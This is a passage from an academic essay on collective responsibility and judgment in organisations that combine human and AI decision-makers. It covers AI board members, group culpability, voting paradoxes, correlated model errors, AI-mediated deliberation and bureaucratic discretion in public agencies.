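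Schmitz and Bryson write about public bodies, but their view also applies to the toymaker. A vote on the board helps to set the company's direction, so they would object as soon as an AI system replaced the first retiring director. They would accept giving all ten human directors an AI research assistant, provided the directors could check its work. They would also object to counting each AI system as one director. Ten people are ten separate sources of judgment, but Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI systems come in countable units that replace people one for one. If the same model sits in three seats, it is far from obvious that the board has three new directors.

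This view is most open to doubt in the line it draws between setting a direction and carrying it out. Software that removes the emergency payment from a caseworker's menu changes the agency's policy towards people in hardship, even though it looks like a ligament on the organisation chart. Schmitz and Bryson themselves note that such systems tend to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and data analysts. An organisation that wants to follow their advice has to look at what each system determines, whatever its place on the chart.

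### Members without a conscience

Some philosophers are willing to call AI systems members, but it is hard to say where membership should stop. If everything that contributes to a group's work is a member, even a franking machine counts, but if members must be conscious, a heavily automated organisation has almost none. One proposal ties membership to *agential roles*, positions whose holders have the power to make or change the group's commitments, for example by casting a director's vote or refusing a claim in an agency's name. On this account, a system that holds such a role is a member even if it has no consciousness, knowledge, intentions or moral capacities, so the toymaker's board would still have ten members in its tenth year.

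It does not follow that the company could still be blamed. The philosopher Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has none, so it is not culpable.
2. AI systems, at least current and near-future ones, have no such grasp.
3. A group grasps moral matters through members who do. When people at an aircraft maker recognise that "we" have cut too many corners, the company can act on this by hiring better safety inspectors.
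4. A group that includes AI systems can therefore keep its moral grasp, because its human members still supply it.
5. But an agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
6. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

So a mixed group with its humans in the wrong places will often not be culpable for what it does, however bad that is. Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which places are right, and the toymaker example shows how much a group's culpability depends on the answer.

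If only votes matter, the human directors can order a recall by themselves until the fifth retirement leaves them one vote short. After the sixth, the AI systems can approve a dangerous toy even if every human on the board objects. But a human chair with a veto could still block one in the ninth year. And if the first director to retire is the one who decides which injury reports reach the board, the nine remaining people may have enough votes to order a recall but not know that one is needed. In that case the humans lose control in the first year, at least over how the board responds to injuries.

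A more general thesis, which covers duties as well as blame, is that a mixed group can have a moral property, such as an obligation, only if morally capable members hold suitable roles across the group and remain causally and normatively connected to its actions. The thesis rests on the claim that a group cannot have a moral property that none of its members has. Anyone who thinks moral properties can emerge from how a group is organised will reject that claim.

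Storrs-Fox argues against ignoring the machines and blaming the human members as a group of their own. The left-handed employees of a company are not normally a group agent, since they have no goals or actions as left-handers and nothing coordinates them apart from the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI systems would not make them one. Likewise, the toymaker's last five human directors are not a group agent separate from the company. This seems right as long as the remaining people are unorganised. If those five met before each board meeting to agree on a common line, they might well become a group agent, but they would then be responsible only for what their caucus did, not for everything the toymaker did.

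Storrs-Fox argues, as Pettit does about the ferry, that blaming each person separately may not be enough, because the individual shares of blame may be too small for the wrong. His example is Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a significant and known risk. He thinks the British state was fully culpable even if no single doctor, manager or minister was. He would therefore require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible.

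### What the human members contribute

List's work gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that moral grasp has to come from people. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. A company takes in information from many sources, combines it, updates its view of the world and acts, using committees and rules where a computer uses circuits. If agency can exist in a brain, a computer or a company, it cannot depend on a particular material.

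List applies the same reasoning to morality. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge its actions with reasons and get reasons back. A referee suggested to List that a company might be conversable only because its members are. He replied that the company as a whole must be conversable, but that it doesn't matter how it manages this. On this view, replacing people with software doesn't in itself make the toymaker a worse moral agent. That depends on how well the new directors judge right and wrong, and the company could in principle improve.

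Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä take the opposite position in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They argue that robots cannot be autonomous in the way responsibility requires, because they are engineered. Companies are designed too, and List reads Hakli and Mäkelä as denying responsibility to both. But a company's human members can reject the founders' design, for instance by voting to change what the company is for. An AI director could do the same only if its supplier had left it free to, so the supplier's contract matters much more than List's comparison suggests.

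Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, thinks that people contribute a capacity to feel that no committee rule can replace. She argues that complex machines can already meet the three conditions for responsibility that List and Pettit use. Whatever entitles us to say that a company understands the moral judgments it makes would also entitle us to say it of a machine. But in her view nobody should blame the machine, because it cannot feel anything. Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, blame aims to make its target feel remorse, and forgiveness is a response to sincere remorse.

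Collins adds a condition, the capacity for *moral self-awareness*, by which she means a felt awareness that "I" have done wrong, am doing wrong or will do wrong. A company can have this awareness through a member who is aware that the company has done wrong, provided that her awareness falls within the remit of her role, arises because of that role and while she is performing it, and is from the company's point of view. If a director reads about a child injured by one of the company's products and feels, as a director, that "we should have recalled it in March", Collins would count the feeling as the company's. She would not count the director's hunger during a meeting, because no part of the director's role calls for it.

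One human director is enough to meet this condition, so for Collins the decisive year is the tenth. Perhaps even then a complaints clerk could feel the company's guilt, if its culture made that part of the job. The condition is easy to meet, and by itself it would be a poor safeguard. In the ninth year the last human director may feel dreadful about a toy and be outvoted nine to one. The company would then have someone to feel its remorse, but it could not act on that remorse unless she could also affect the decision. Collins's condition adds to the requirement of control and does not replace it.

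In the dispute over whether felt remorse is needed at all, Björnsson and Hess argued that a company can have states that play the same role as guilt. If they are right, an AI director might supply such states as well. Collins also separates blame from duty. In earlier work she argued that a group's decision-making procedures are enough for it to act and bear duties. On her view, a toymaker run entirely by AI directors might have a duty to recall a dangerous toy, yet not be blameworthy for failing to do so if nobody in the company could feel that the company had done wrong.

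### Testing the premise about moral grasp

Storrs-Fox's second premise, that AI systems cannot grasp moral matters, is partly testable, and researchers published a lot of relevant work in 2026, some of it on what a test would have to show. In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons), since a model might merely imitate the surface of moral reasoning. According to UAB, the university where one of them works, they conclude that current methods do not prove competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and denies that current models have moral competence in a strong sense, which includes responsibility and concern for others. That definition presupposes much of what the toymaker example is meant to find out.

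The most favourable results come from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. When models wrote free-form answers, they met only about 60–75% of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also asked three leading models to write the lists themselves for a sample of 100 dilemmas. The models' lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points and added many that the philosophers had left out.

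That is strong evidence that models can spot what is morally relevant in a written case. It is weaker evidence about their judgment, because a very small model (LLaMA 3.2 3B) captured 81%, almost as much as the best. If small and large models do about equally well on a task, it probably measures knowledge of the considerations that usually come up. Another AI model did the scoring, and many of the additional points concerned how to frame an analysis. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

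Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models do. They put nine frontier models in charge of simulated jobs with a dilemma in each. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions say to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran 10,500 trials per model. They did not say which choice was right in the ambiguous cases. Instead they asked for four kinds of coherence:

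- Rewording the case should not change the decision.
- As the stakes rise, the decision may switch once but should not go back and forth.
- The model should not decide as if by tossing a coin.
- When everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

No model was coherent across all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed the share of runs in which a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

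A director whose vote depends on how somebody phrased the memo is even further from Fischer and Ravizza's intelligible pattern of responding to reasons than the toymaker that saw no reason to act on thirty injuries. Still, the figure of 99 points is an extreme, and the scenarios forced a quick choice between two options. Libert and colleagues also designed their test to need no human baseline, so it cannot show that ten human directors would do better.

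The two studies are compatible if models are better at stating moral principles than at following them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found signs of this in some of the 13 models it covered. Nearly all the models' explanations resembled the top two stages of a six-stage scale of moral development, where people appeal to social contracts and universal principles. Some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged low on the scale, a mismatch the study calls "moral decoupling".

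On this evidence, Storrs-Fox's premise is too strong if "some sensitivity" to moral matters means recognising moral considerations, because models plainly do that. The premise is much more plausible if the phrase means that a grasp of moral matters guides decisions in a stable way. The toymaker could compensate for some of the instability, for instance by putting every recall decision to its AI directors in five wordings and referring it to a person whenever the answers differed. That would work only while a person still had the authority to decide.

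Better models would change some of these views but not others. If a future system gave consistent verdicts and could defend them, List would have no reason to prefer a human in the tenth seat, and Storrs-Fox would have to accept that AI members could supply a group's moral understanding. Collins would still want someone in the company who could feel that it had done wrong. Schmitz and Bryson's objection would also remain, because it concerns who can alter the system. If one supplier's model occupies six of the ten seats, a software update can change how the board's majority votes overnight, without any director having heard a new argument.

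## Collective judgment when AI supplies the premises

An AI system can determine what a company does without having a seat on its board. The toymaker, for example, could leave three human directors in charge of recalls but have a system answer one of the questions on which their decision depends. Forming a group judgment is harder than it sounds even without AI, so it helps to look at that case before considering what the system changes.

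### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose the toymaker's policy is to recall a toy if and only if it has a dangerous defect (statement *p*) and many of the toys are still in use (statement *q*). Director A believes both statements. Director B believes *p* but thinks most families threw the toy away years ago. Director C believes *q* but sees no defect.

| | *p*: dangerous defect? | *q*: still in use? | *p* and *q*: recall? |
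|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel holds, each by two votes to one, that the toy is dangerous, that many are still in use, and that the company should not recall it. These judgments are inconsistent even though each director's own judgments are consistent. If a parent asked why the toy had not been recalled, the panel could not give an answer that fitted its own findings.

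The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma. It arises when each premise has majority support but only a minority supports all of them. In one of his examples, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each premise.

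A group can also face the dilemma when it votes on premises and conclusion at different meetings. Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may say yes, which leaves the party with an inconsistent set of policies even if each member's own views are consistent.

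### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting is not the culprit. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered every procedure that takes the members' judgments on a set of connected statements and returns judgments for the group. They set three conditions:

- *Universal domain:* the procedure works for any combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
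- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity:* the group's judgment on a statement depends only on what members think of that statement, and depends on it in the same way for every statement.

They proved that no procedure meeting all three conditions can guarantee rational judgments for the group. "Rational" here means complete (the group accepts each statement or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The result holds with as few as two members and two statements, *p* and *q*, provided the agenda also includes "*p* and *q*" and its negation.

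So a group has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can drop completeness and take no position on a statement unless nearly everyone agrees. With *k* statements to vote on, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions. The recall panel votes on three statements, so it would need more than two-thirds, which means all three directors. But they don't all agree on any of the statements, so the panel would have no view about the toy. A group can instead drop anonymity and give one member the last word, or drop universal domain and rely on discussion to bring members' views into line.

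The usual remedy is to drop systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote only on *p* and *q*, and the rest is deduced from those votes. The panel then recalls the toy, and B and C must help carry out a decision that each thinks is a mistake. In Pettit's example, the workers likewise pay for a guard that none of them would have voted to buy.

The remedy works only if the members agree on which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit admit that nothing determines this in advance. A director who feels surer that a recall would be wrong than that the toy is dangerous may want to reason backwards and give up *p*. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has considerable power over the result.

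### Why the judgment is the group's own

Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will come under pressure to reason in this way. It has to make judgments to act, and as these accumulate, they limit what it can consistently decide next. A group that ignored this constraint would work against itself and lose the trust of members and outsiders. Most such groups therefore "collectivize reason", as he puts it, by keeping the group's own judgments consistent, and so acquire what he later called a constructed voice.

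When a panel of directors reasons from premises to decide on a recall, an observer can't find out what the group thinks by counting the directors who favour one. The observer has to follow the panel's reasoning and may arrive at a conclusion that no member holds, so in that sense the judgment is the group's own.

Applying a rule for combining votes doesn't seem to count as reasoning in a single decision, since a spreadsheet could do it. But over a run of decisions, the directors will sometimes find that a recall conflicts with what they decided about a similar toy last year. They then have to choose which judgment to abandon, and the voting rule doesn't settle that choice.

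Pettit also considers the objection that something might behave like an agent only because of "remote control". In 2003 he dismissed it in a sentence, because a group of people forms its judgments internally. The objection is harder to dismiss when an organisation gets its premises from a supplier's model.

### When a system answers one of the questions

Now suppose the toymaker buys a system that uses sales records and second-hand listings to estimate how many of its toys are still in use. The system has a good track record, and all three directors adopt its answer on *q*.

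| System's answer on *q* | A | B | C | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Recall | Recall | No recall | Recall |
| No | No recall | No recall | No recall | No recall |

The contradiction has disappeared and can't return while the directors keep deferring, so the panel no longer needs a premise-based procedure. If all three accept *q*, each director's view on the recall matches their view on *p*, so a majority for *p* is a majority for the recall. If all three reject *q*, all three reject the recall.

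In practice, this is much closer to the escape route in which somebody has the last word, though here it is the system, which isn't a member, that has it. It only looks like the route in which members' views converge. Because two of the three directors believe that the toy is dangerous, the recall now depends on the system's answer on *q*. The system can block any recall, but the directors still control *p*, so it can't bring one about if a majority of them see no defect.

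The panel's judgments now fit together at each meeting, but this does not necessarily make the panel more rational over time. Pettit also expects an agent to give up beliefs when it meets evidence against them. Suppose a shop manager tells the directors that parents bring the toy in for repair every week. Directors who judge *q* for themselves can change their minds immediately, but directors who defer to the system will do so only if the manager's news reaches it. And if the supplier retrains the model and its answer changes, the panel will contradict what it decided in the spring even though nothing about the toys has changed. Pettit thinks groups cannot avoid such conflicts with past decisions, and deferring to the system does not prevent them.

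The panel's judgment can still be its own when a premise comes from outside. A court that accepts a laboratory's blood test still reaches its own verdict, and Pettit allows that a group can register and endorse facts that others have perceived. But the directors must endorse the system's answer, not just receive it. They endorse it if they had good reasons to rely on the system for this question and would notice if it began to go wrong. If they have merely stopped questioning it, the judgment on *q* is no longer theirs, and the panel is more consistent but its decisions are less its own.

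How much is lost depends on the content of *q*. The number of toys still in use is a matter of fact. If *q* were instead "the danger is serious enough to justify the cost of a recall", directors who deferred to the system would be letting it decide how much risk to children the company accepts. A company must be able to make that kind of judgment to deserve blame.

People can instead settle the values and have software apply them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system used time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained, and people asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and to urgent cases. After public consultations with patients and doctors, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables. The public had a real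 part in setting those premises, but the process took 20 years.

Deference also makes it harder to say who answers for a decision. List uses the example of a court whose verdict every judge personally rejects to show that we cannot always assign blame according to who voted for the outcome. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) report a theorem by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this type, a procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmentation (roughly, different people answering for different features of the outcome) must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship at least makes it clear whom to blame, but the toymaker's panel has something like a dictator on *q* that probably cannot bear blame.

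### Better advisers, worse panel

Leave authorship aside and suppose that *q* has a right answer. Each director gets such questions right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any of its members. This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that as a group of independent, better-than-chance voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right. In practice, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting requires that individuals do better than chance and that their errors not be highly correlated.

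Suppose the directors now have a model that is right 85% of the time. Each director who adopts its answers improves by five percentage points. But if all three adopt them, the panel is right only 85% of the time, and its mistakes rise from 104 to 150 per 1,000 decisions. Deferring is still the better policy for each director alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a related result in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for separate decision-makers, such as employers who screen job applicants. When they all adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before.

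A model must be right more than 89.6% of the time to beat the three directors, more than 94.2% to beat five such directors, and more than 98.0% to beat nine. These thresholds overstate how accurate the directors are, however, because directors who read the same file and trained in the same profession tend to make the same mistakes. If the three necessarily reach the same judgment in more than about 48% of cases and judge independently in the rest, even the model that is right 85% of the time does better than they do.

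The company could also treat the model as one of three voters, with two directors who commit themselves before seeing its answer.

| Who settles *q* | Model right 85% of the time | 92% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent directors | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Three directors who all defer to the model | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Two independent directors and the model, by majority | 91.2% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

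The mixed panel does best until the model reaches about 94% accuracy. Above that, the two people outvote the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong. As models improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep human votes on factual questions, and on some questions it has no doubt already stopped being a reason. The case for keeping people involved in those decisions will have to rest on other grounds.

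Part of that argument is that a panel can use independent votes to judge how reliable its decision is. Three independent directors who are each right 80% of the time are unanimous in 52% of cases, and their unanimous decisions are right 98.5% of the time. When they split, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is a good reason to look again. Directors who all defer to the model are always unanimous, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than the model's single answer, though someone who reads "3–0" in the minutes will think it is much stronger.

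Disagreement is normal on a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of them. They suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often an independent one would. If the real panel still splits less often after adjusting for easy questions and unequal skill, they call the shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence that the members depend on one another. The toymaker could make this comparison using its own minutes. Its directors should split on nearly half of cases. If they split on only one in twenty, either they are much better judges than anyone thought or they are no longer judging independently.

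The same arithmetic applies to the choice between voting on the premises and voting directly on the recall. If each director is 80% accurate on *p* and on *q*, and both are true, a panel that votes on the premises orders the recall 80% of the time, and a panel that votes on the conclusion does so 70% of the time. If only one of the two is true, the premise-based panel orders a needless recall 9% of the time and the conclusion-based panel 7%. A company that wants to avoid injuries more than needless recalls therefore has a reason, apart from consistency, to prefer the premise-based procedure.

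### Whether different models make different mistakes

Giving each director a different model solves the problem only if the models fail on different cases, but so far they often fail on the same ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models come from three companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical among human forecasters. The 0.77 is partly a result of how Spiro measures error, which is by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any misconception. The comparison with humans is also limited because the human figure comes from other research on different questions.

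*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

These are older or mixed groups of models. Two studies from 2025, cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found that errors are more correlated among more capable models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a second model then does less to catch those that remain.

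Independence among models is valuable when it can be achieved. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a statistical method that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. The weights correlated with the independence of a model's errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its individual accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that letting models discuss their estimates reduced error, except in groups made up of copies of a single model.

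Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that reliance on one algorithm is a problem in itself. They point out that an engineer can combine many different algorithms into a single "ensemble", which will perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. This seems right about accuracy, and it shows that the danger comes from a lack of different judgments rather than from the number of systems an organisation buys. But somebody still has to find judgments that differ, and at present a panel of people who have not yet seen the AI's output may be one of the easier sources.

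Whether people's own judgments become less diverse when they consult the same models is much less certain. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but no more than expected if the forecasters were learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, so directors with a full agenda and no forecasting record might well behave differently. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups tended to treat correlated signals as independent, so people who copy the same source may overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides.

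### AI as a mediator

An AI system can also help members reach a view together without supplying the premises. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. In the experiment, members ranked the top drafts themselves and wrote criticisms, and the machine produced revised drafts for another vote.

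*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues add that groups were less divided afterwards and that a demographically representative British sample gave similar results. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities somewhat more than proportional weight after incorporating the criticisms.

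In List and Pettit's terms, this is the convergence route. The members have more authorship of the result than the recall panel had when it deferred on *q*, because they wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and chose the final text. The process also partly avoids the discursive dilemma, because members vote on one connected text instead of a list of separate statements. However, the text may not fit the group's earlier decisions, and the fact that people like a statement is weak evidence that it is true or wise.

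*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas never held that discussion should steer towards consensus. The concern has some force for organisations. If C is right that the toy has no defect, the toymaker is better off with an unresolved disagreement than with a statement all three directors can accept.

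*Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator that can handle thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives would save a great deal of time, but members who never heard the arguments are less likely to have changed their minds. They may also be less willing to act on the outcome, which Pettit's account of a group's voice requires them to do.

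### Knowledge that never reaches the decision

Groups often decide badly because the facts they need are scattered among members who do not mention them. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member's information favours the wrong option and only the combined information reveals the right one.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group's five members had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts, the city of Eldoron scored six (good points minus bad) and Myloria scored two. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in each selection Myloria scored three and Eldoron one or two. Some groups had no help, and some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had either a human facilitator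 or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted at least every 90 seconds and often called on quiet members by name.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of those without it. But the decisions did not improve, as 23% of groups with the facilitator chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

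The reason seems to lie in how the groups weighed the facts. Had the groups with the AI facilitator simply added up the good and bad points that members actually mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen Eldoron. They had enough of the premises and then voted on the conclusion, with facts about Myloria counting for more than facts about its rivals. A chair who insisted on a premise-based procedure might have helped them more than a better conversationalist. (The scoring treats all facts as equally important, though, and a group may reasonably think that transport matters more than humidity.)

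Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, ran similar tests on groups of AI agents and asked whether a failing group needs a more capable model or better rules. In one puzzle, 16 clue cards together identified one of 12 possible answers, but no agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. Under the better rules, each agent copied its clues into a shared table, and a check compared every entry with the original card. A small model (Llama 3.1 8B) with these rules beat a much larger one (Llama 3.3 70B) without them by 58 percentage points. The small model's accuracy depended heavily on how many of the cards the group held, rising from 26% when three agents held two each to 100% when four agents held all 16 between them.

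In another test, several reports repeated the same misleading clue, as three directors might repeat one model's answer. Voting and debate did not correct the error. With each report checked against the original record, the small model scored 68 points higher than the large one.

Han also found that such rules can stop helping when the models have all the raw material and only have to organise it. In three set-ups of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from rules that did the organising for it, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. Better models will probably make many of an organisation's forms and summaries unnecessary. The puzzles are artificial, because the cards always contain the answer and a simple check is enough to distinguish a good record from a bad one, which is rarely true of a company. But the result about missing clues should hold however capable the model is. If a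 packer at the toymaker notices that the glass eyes on a bear come loose and has nobody to tell, neither the directors nor the system that advises them can take it into account.

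## Responding to the particular case in public agencies

In a public agency, the caseworker is the person most like the toymaker's packer. She learns, for example, that a man has no payslip for March because he spent the month in hospital. Whether the agency can take that into account depends largely on her discretion, meaning her freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Software can reduce that discretion, move it to somebody else or occasionally increase it. Public agencies are a good place to study these effects because courts and inquiries have forced several of them to open their files.

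### What caseworkers add to the rules

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in giving out benefits or penalties. Legislators write general rules in advance, so someone has to decide whether a particular applicant is employable or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, quote Lipsky's conclusion that such decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

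Discretion bears on the first of the three tests, whether an organisation notices moral reasons and acts on them, because a rule can include only the reasons its writers thought of. The man's illness is a reason to wait for his payslip even if no regulation mentions hospitals. The agency can act on that reason through the caseworker if she can extend the deadline, but not if she can only enter a date, even if she understands the reason. Her discretion also helps with self-correction, since after the tenth such patient she may tell her manager that the deadline is bad.

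Officials use their freedom in different ways. Bernardo Zacka, who studied an American anti-poverty agency while working at its reception desk, describes three attitudes they tend to fall into. Some grow indifferent and process people as files. Some become enforcers who look for cheats, and others care for a few clients so intensively that they have little time for the rest. This is why Schmitz and Bryson, following Zacka, value a mixture of outlooks.

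### How discretion moves to system designers

A public agency can lose most of its ability to respond to the particular case without deciding to give it up. Bovens and Zouridis describe how this happened with Dutch student grants, where officials once decided almost everything and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. But when a computer takes over one step, staff have to standardise the steps before it. A printed letter requires a fixed list of possible decisions, which requires a standard assessment, which requires a standard form. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected.

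Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a *system-level bureaucracy*. Discretion now belongs to the designers, lawyers and programmers who decide what a vague term in a statute means in code. In the student grants system, they chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court did not accept it. Their reading applied to every student in the country, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only her own clients.

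Their other example is the speeding fine. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign was missing might persuade the prosecutor to reduce the fine. Then cameras and a central computer took over, and a new law fixed the amount regardless of circumstances. Some of the rigidity in such systems therefore comes from legislators, who rewrite the law in a form a computer can apply.

Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organisations that use data science to decide where to direct their resources. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) review a long dispute over whether technology curtails officials' discretion or helps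 them use it better. They conclude that AI mostly redistributes discretion, reducing it in routine work and sometimes enhancing it in complex cases. One Dutch study they cite found that a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions on subsidies but not how much discretion went into them. Managers who rely on such records may therefore automate a job without knowing how much judgment it involved.

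An agency's capacity to respond to reasons depends heavily on when somebody exercises discretion. A designer may be as humane as any caseworker and is probably more consistent, but she has to decide before the cases arrive. Unless information about odd cases gets back to her, the agency can respond only to the reasons she foresaw.

### Vredenburgh's indifferent bureaucrat

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) compares AI in government with a street-level bureaucrat, whereas other writers often treat it as a neutral instrument or a kind of policymaker. Her comparison raises the question of what moral disposition the AI has. She argues that AI systems in public administration often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and that using them can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform.

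Uniformity does particular harm on appeal. Suppose six in ten caseworkers would recognise that a hospital stay excuses a missing payslip. If one caseworker decides the claim and another, chosen independently, hears the appeal, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that at least one of them will recognise the excuse. If the same software handles both the claim and the appeal and has no field for hospital stays, the chance is zero for every claimant who was in hospital.

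The claim about indifference is less secure than the claim about uniformity. A system that ranks claimants by suspected fraud is closer to Zacka's enforcer, and an agency could also tell a language model to search every file for benefits that people have failed to claim. Whichever disposition a system had, it would still be the same at every desk. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* makes the related argument that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities and so mishandle atypical cases. This is a fair description of risk scores but fits language models less well, since Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that current models would recognise that a hospital stay is relevant if somebody put it in the file.

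### The case against caseworkers

Human officials can also use their discretion unfairly. The Dutch officials who rang students to ask after them worked in a system that also decided that a girl should get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system will not look out of the window. Schmidt and Scott (2021) argue more generally in *Regulatory discretion* that discretion puts the uniform application of fairness and equality norms at risk.

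There is some evidence that software helps. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the problem, because officials relied on it too heavily. This suggests that having a person sign off what a computer has partly worked out may be worse than either full support or none. But a decision can have high legal quality because it follows the law, even if that law is cruel or nobody designed it for the case in hand.

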